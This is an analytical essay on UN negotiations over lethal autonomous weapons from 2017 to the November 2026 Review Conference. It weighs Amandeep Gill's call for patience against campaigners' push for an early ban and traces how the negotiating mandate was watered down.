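If anything, Gill was replying to the critics, as AFP reported. The Guardian's version of the story, Agence France-Presse's *'Robots are not taking over,' says head of UN body* (2017), made the exchange look more like a debate. Its editors put a line about campaigners warning of an arms race under the headline, directly above Gill's warning about drama.

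### Why the campaigners wanted law early

Wareham had made a fuller argument two days earlier, in Human Rights Watch's *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. Many states had told the meeting that LAWS did not exist and had promised not to acquire them. Wareham welcomed the promises but pointed out that "policy can expire, be overridden, and replaced". This is the best reply to the claim that humans are still in charge, though she made it before Gill spoke. Humans were in charge partly because governments had chosen that policy, and any government could reverse its choice on its own.

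A treaty would make that harder but not impossible. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty, once they felt threatened by Russia.

Wareham also objected to ever letting a machine take a human life, which she called a moral "red line". This objection does not depend on how well the machines work or how soon they arrive, so technical study would not answer it.

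The evidence for an arms race was weaker. Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told delegates in a statement published by ICRAC (2017) that companies had announced autonomous fighter jets, tanks, submarines and swarms of small drones. The Russian arms maker Kalashnikov had announced a combat module that would use neural networks to "identify targets and make decisions". Sharkey admitted that ICRAC could not verify such claims. The announcements show that firms expected armies to want these weapons, but not that the weapons worked. Sharkey said an arms race was beginning to emerge, which is a more modest claim than Walsh's and better supported.

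The Campaign, like Goose, wanted the CCW to negotiate the ban by the end of 2019. Two years could have been enough for the drafting, since the landmine treaty took about a year once Canada had moved it out of the CCW. Two of the experts on Gill's technology panel also thought that states could verify a ban with industry's help, much as they verify the ban on chemical weapons, and Sean Legassick of DeepMind told the panel that the company supported a ban. But any government taking part in the talks could block the timetable.

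### *Slaughterbots*

The Future of Life Institute, which had published the technology founders' letter in August, made *Slaughterbots*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, screened it at the Campaign's event on the Monday. The film opens with a product launch, where an executive demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies at it and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. At the end Russell warns that the drones only combine and shrink existing technologies.

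Gill probably had films like this in mind. The Verge's *Inside the United Nations’ effort to regulate autonomous killer robots* (2018), published nine months after the briefing, calls the film "sensationalistic" and presents the robots remark as an attempt to calm the hysteria around it. This is the reporter's interpretation, but when the reporter brought up tiny drones exploding on people's heads during the interview, Gill answered that images of Terminators or of "drones going berserk" did not help the conversation.

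This is a fair complaint about the film's style. The film is meant to frighten people, and Wareham credits it with much of the press coverage of the talks. But its drones kill the people they were sent to kill rather than going berserk, and whoever sent them is in charge throughout. According to Wareham's statement, the film illustrated the fear that such weapons would spread and "fall into the wrong hands", and telling viewers that humans are still in charge does not address that fear.

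The film is less convincing as an argument for a treaty, because murderers would ignore one. A ban could still make the drones harder to get by stopping armies and companies from mass-producing them, though how much harder depends on how many of the parts are on open sale. Gill was fairly relaxed about this in the Verge interview and pointed out that governments already use export controls on weapons that contain off-the-shelf technology.

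### "No technical barrier"

Izumi Nakamitsu shared some of these fears. In her foreword to the UNODA collection, she wrote that LAWS might lower the barriers to using force and appeal to "unsophisticated and unscrupulous non-State actors", and that it might be hard to establish who was responsible for an attack. She called these prospects urgent because there was "today no technical barrier" to deploying the weapons, only normative ones.

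The experts on Gill's technology panel supported Nakamitsu's view on crude weapons, but not on ones that could comply with IHL. That combination is bad because it means a period, perhaps a long one, in which armies can deploy autonomous weapons but cannot make them distinguish properly between civilians and combatants, and only restraint prevents their use.

Yet Nakamitsu asked for very little. She saw an emerging consensus that states should not leave the selection and attack of targets entirely to machines, and hoped that the November talks would help them "further build understanding". The campaigners could cite her on the danger, but her proposed response was much closer to Gill's plan.

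### The case for patience

The best reason to wait was that the rule was hard to write. Some delegations wanted a person to be able to stop any attack after launching it. Others replied that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene, and that many existing weapons cannot be supervised in real time, according to the United Nations' *Chair’s summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). A treaty that strictly required the ability to stop every attack would ban ordinary missiles, while one that required only that a person launch the weapon would ban almost nothing. A useful rule has to fall between the two, and probably has to depend on what the weapon attacks, where, and for how long.

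The United States argued that autonomy could save civilians. In papers quoted by AP, it said that autonomous functions could guide missiles and bombs more accurately, "reducing the likelihood of inadvertently striking civilians", and that autonomous defences could intercept incoming fire. It also said that defining LAWS was "premature".

The ban that the campaigners wanted would still allow a missile that flies more accurately to a target chosen by a person, so better guidance is a weak objection to it. Defensive systems are a harder case because they choose their own targets, but those targets are mostly rockets and shells, and a treaty could exempt these systems. The American argument is therefore an objection to a badly drafted ban, but it does not show that states should have no new rules.

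Other military effects are harder to predict. In 2019 several delegations worried that governments would go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. Another view was that a government that had lost machines rather than people would feel less pressure to retaliate at once. Both effects seem plausible, and it is difficult to say which would be larger.

The possible civilian benefits were a poor reason to wait, because the campaigners did not want to restrict civilian AI. Sharkey told the delegates that ICRAC wanted to prohibit autonomy only in selecting targets and applying violent force. Gill's technology panel also seemed to agree that a ban would not interfere with other uses.

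### 2018 to 2025

The 2019 target was at risk within five months. At the April 2018 session, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States explicitly rejected negotiating new law, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) reported, and about two dozen other states, mostly European, saw no need for it yet. In August, the United States and Russia blocked another attempt at binding restrictions, according to Klare's (2018) *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban ‘Killer Robots’*.

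The group did agree that August, with Gill still in the chair, on ten "possible guiding principles", which are listed in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). They include that IHL applies in full and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another is that policy makers should not anthropomorphise the technology, which is similar to Gill's remark about robots. The group added an eleventh principle in 2019, on how humans and machines interact, and the CCW's parties endorsed the full set that November. None of the principles is binding. Goose's deadline passed a month later without a treaty or negotiations on one. Digital Watch reports that the group could not agree on conclusions in 2021.

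In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had hunted down retreating soldiers in 2020 with drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2. The panel wrote that these systems could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had attacked anyone in autonomous mode, or that one had killed anyone, though many news stories treated the report as describing the first time a robot had killed someone on its own initiative. The manufacturer said that the drone could not attack unless an operator chose the target.

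Outsiders may be unable to settle disputes like this one. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who had testified at the CCW's first informal meeting, explained in Carnegie Council's *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2023) that whether a person or a machine made the decision "may be the difference between software code and a switch". This is also a problem for the campaigners, because inspectors checking compliance with a treaty would have to detect the same difference.

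In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that lock on to a target picked by an operator and complete the attack alone if jamming cuts the radio link. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes these drones because a person selects the target, but having software select it would be a small further step. Activists said in November 2026 that armies had in a few cases, though not widely, used drones able to strike independently, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). As of August 2026, experts had no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon targeting people. So Walsh seems to have been right that armies were racing to develop autonomy, but wrong, so far, about weapons of mass destruction. Armies may have respected the normative barrier that Nakamitsu described more than the campaigners feared, or they may have crossed it without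 anyone being able to prove it.

Support for new rules grew during these years. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. Russia and India were among the four states that voted against it. A second resolution, passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, set up consultations in New York. The resolutions are not binding, but they make it hard to argue that most governments were still undecided.

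By then the group in Geneva was working on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revised after each round of talks. The version in the United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024) describes LAWS as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage a target without further intervention by a human operator. Most delegations found this definition broadly acceptable, and it is very close to the one Norway proposed in November 2017. It had hardly changed in seven years of study, which is strong evidence that states did not need those years to find a definition. States were still arguing about the word "lethal" and about whether to write "human" before "control".

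The study did improve the proposed rules. In 2017 delegations had mostly argued for or against a ban. The rolling text would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulate the rest by limiting the types of target, the area and duration of an operation, and the number of attacks. These limits address Neil Davison's worry about a weapon that searches a wide area for hours. Many delegations supported this approach, though a few still thought existing law was enough. The combination of prohibition and regulation is probably a better design than a one-line ban drafted in 2018 would have been, and the best result of the slow approach.

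### The Review Conference of November 2026

In September 2026 the group adopted a report on its work that the United States and Russia had weakened considerably, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the Review Conference two months later is detailed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. The wording then changed as follows:

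| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
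| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing it to accept any negotiations. Ziegler reports that the United States also opposed a specific mandate for a binding treaty. States have until 2028 to produce the instrument, and they left open whether it will be binding.

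The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. Nakamitsu called it a "significant achievement", but conceded that it could also be seen as a disappointment, since the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had hoped for a binding deal that year. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, saw it as two more years of delay. The mandate is slightly stronger than the previous one, which allowed the group to formulate only "elements of an instrument", but much weaker than what Goose had wanted nine years earlier.

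States failed that night because they disagreed about whether to negotiate and whether to prohibit anything, not because they could not understand the technology or describe the weapons. This undermines Gill's appeal to complexity as an explanation for the delay, at least by 2026. Still, more urgency from the chair in 2017 would not necessarily have produced a treaty. Russia and the United States were already blocking binding rules in 2018, and they were still blocking them after eight more years of appeals to hurry.

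### What Gill has said since

Gill was more even-handed in the Verge interview of August 2018 than in his quotations from the previous November. He said that making policy out of fear was "not a good idea", but neither was being "paralyzed into inaction" or "cavalier about the risk". He thought the problem was best framed as a loss of human control. He described a ban as one option among several, none of which had consensus, and said that as chair he had no view on which one states should take. He also doubted that a treaty would achieve much unless governments and industry acted at the same time.

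When Gill spoke to the Carnegie Council in February 2023, by then as Guterres's envoy on technology, he sounded more like his former critics. He said that "time is of the essence" and that the discussion had to lead to "actions and outcomes". He also cited Guterres's position that machines should not have the power to decide over life and death.

Gill still defended starting with principles. In 2017 he had warned that the subject was too complex to rush, but now he argued that principles were the faster route, because states might take years to reach consensus on a treaty and then agree on something nearly meaningless. The outcome of the Review Conference has since supported his view of treaties, at least in the CCW. It is much less clear whether the principles have changed what armies do. Gill cited armed forces' references to them as evidence, but acknowledged that nobody could check compliance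 except through the weapons reviews that some countries carry out. He said people would "get tired of principles" if governments did not put them into practice.

NDTV headlined a later interview with Gill "AI Needs Rules, Not Panic. A Ban on All Killer Robots". "Rules, not panic" is close to what he told reporters in 2017. Personal support for a ban would be new, but a headline is weak evidence of it, and as Guterres's envoy he may have been giving Guterres's view rather than his own.
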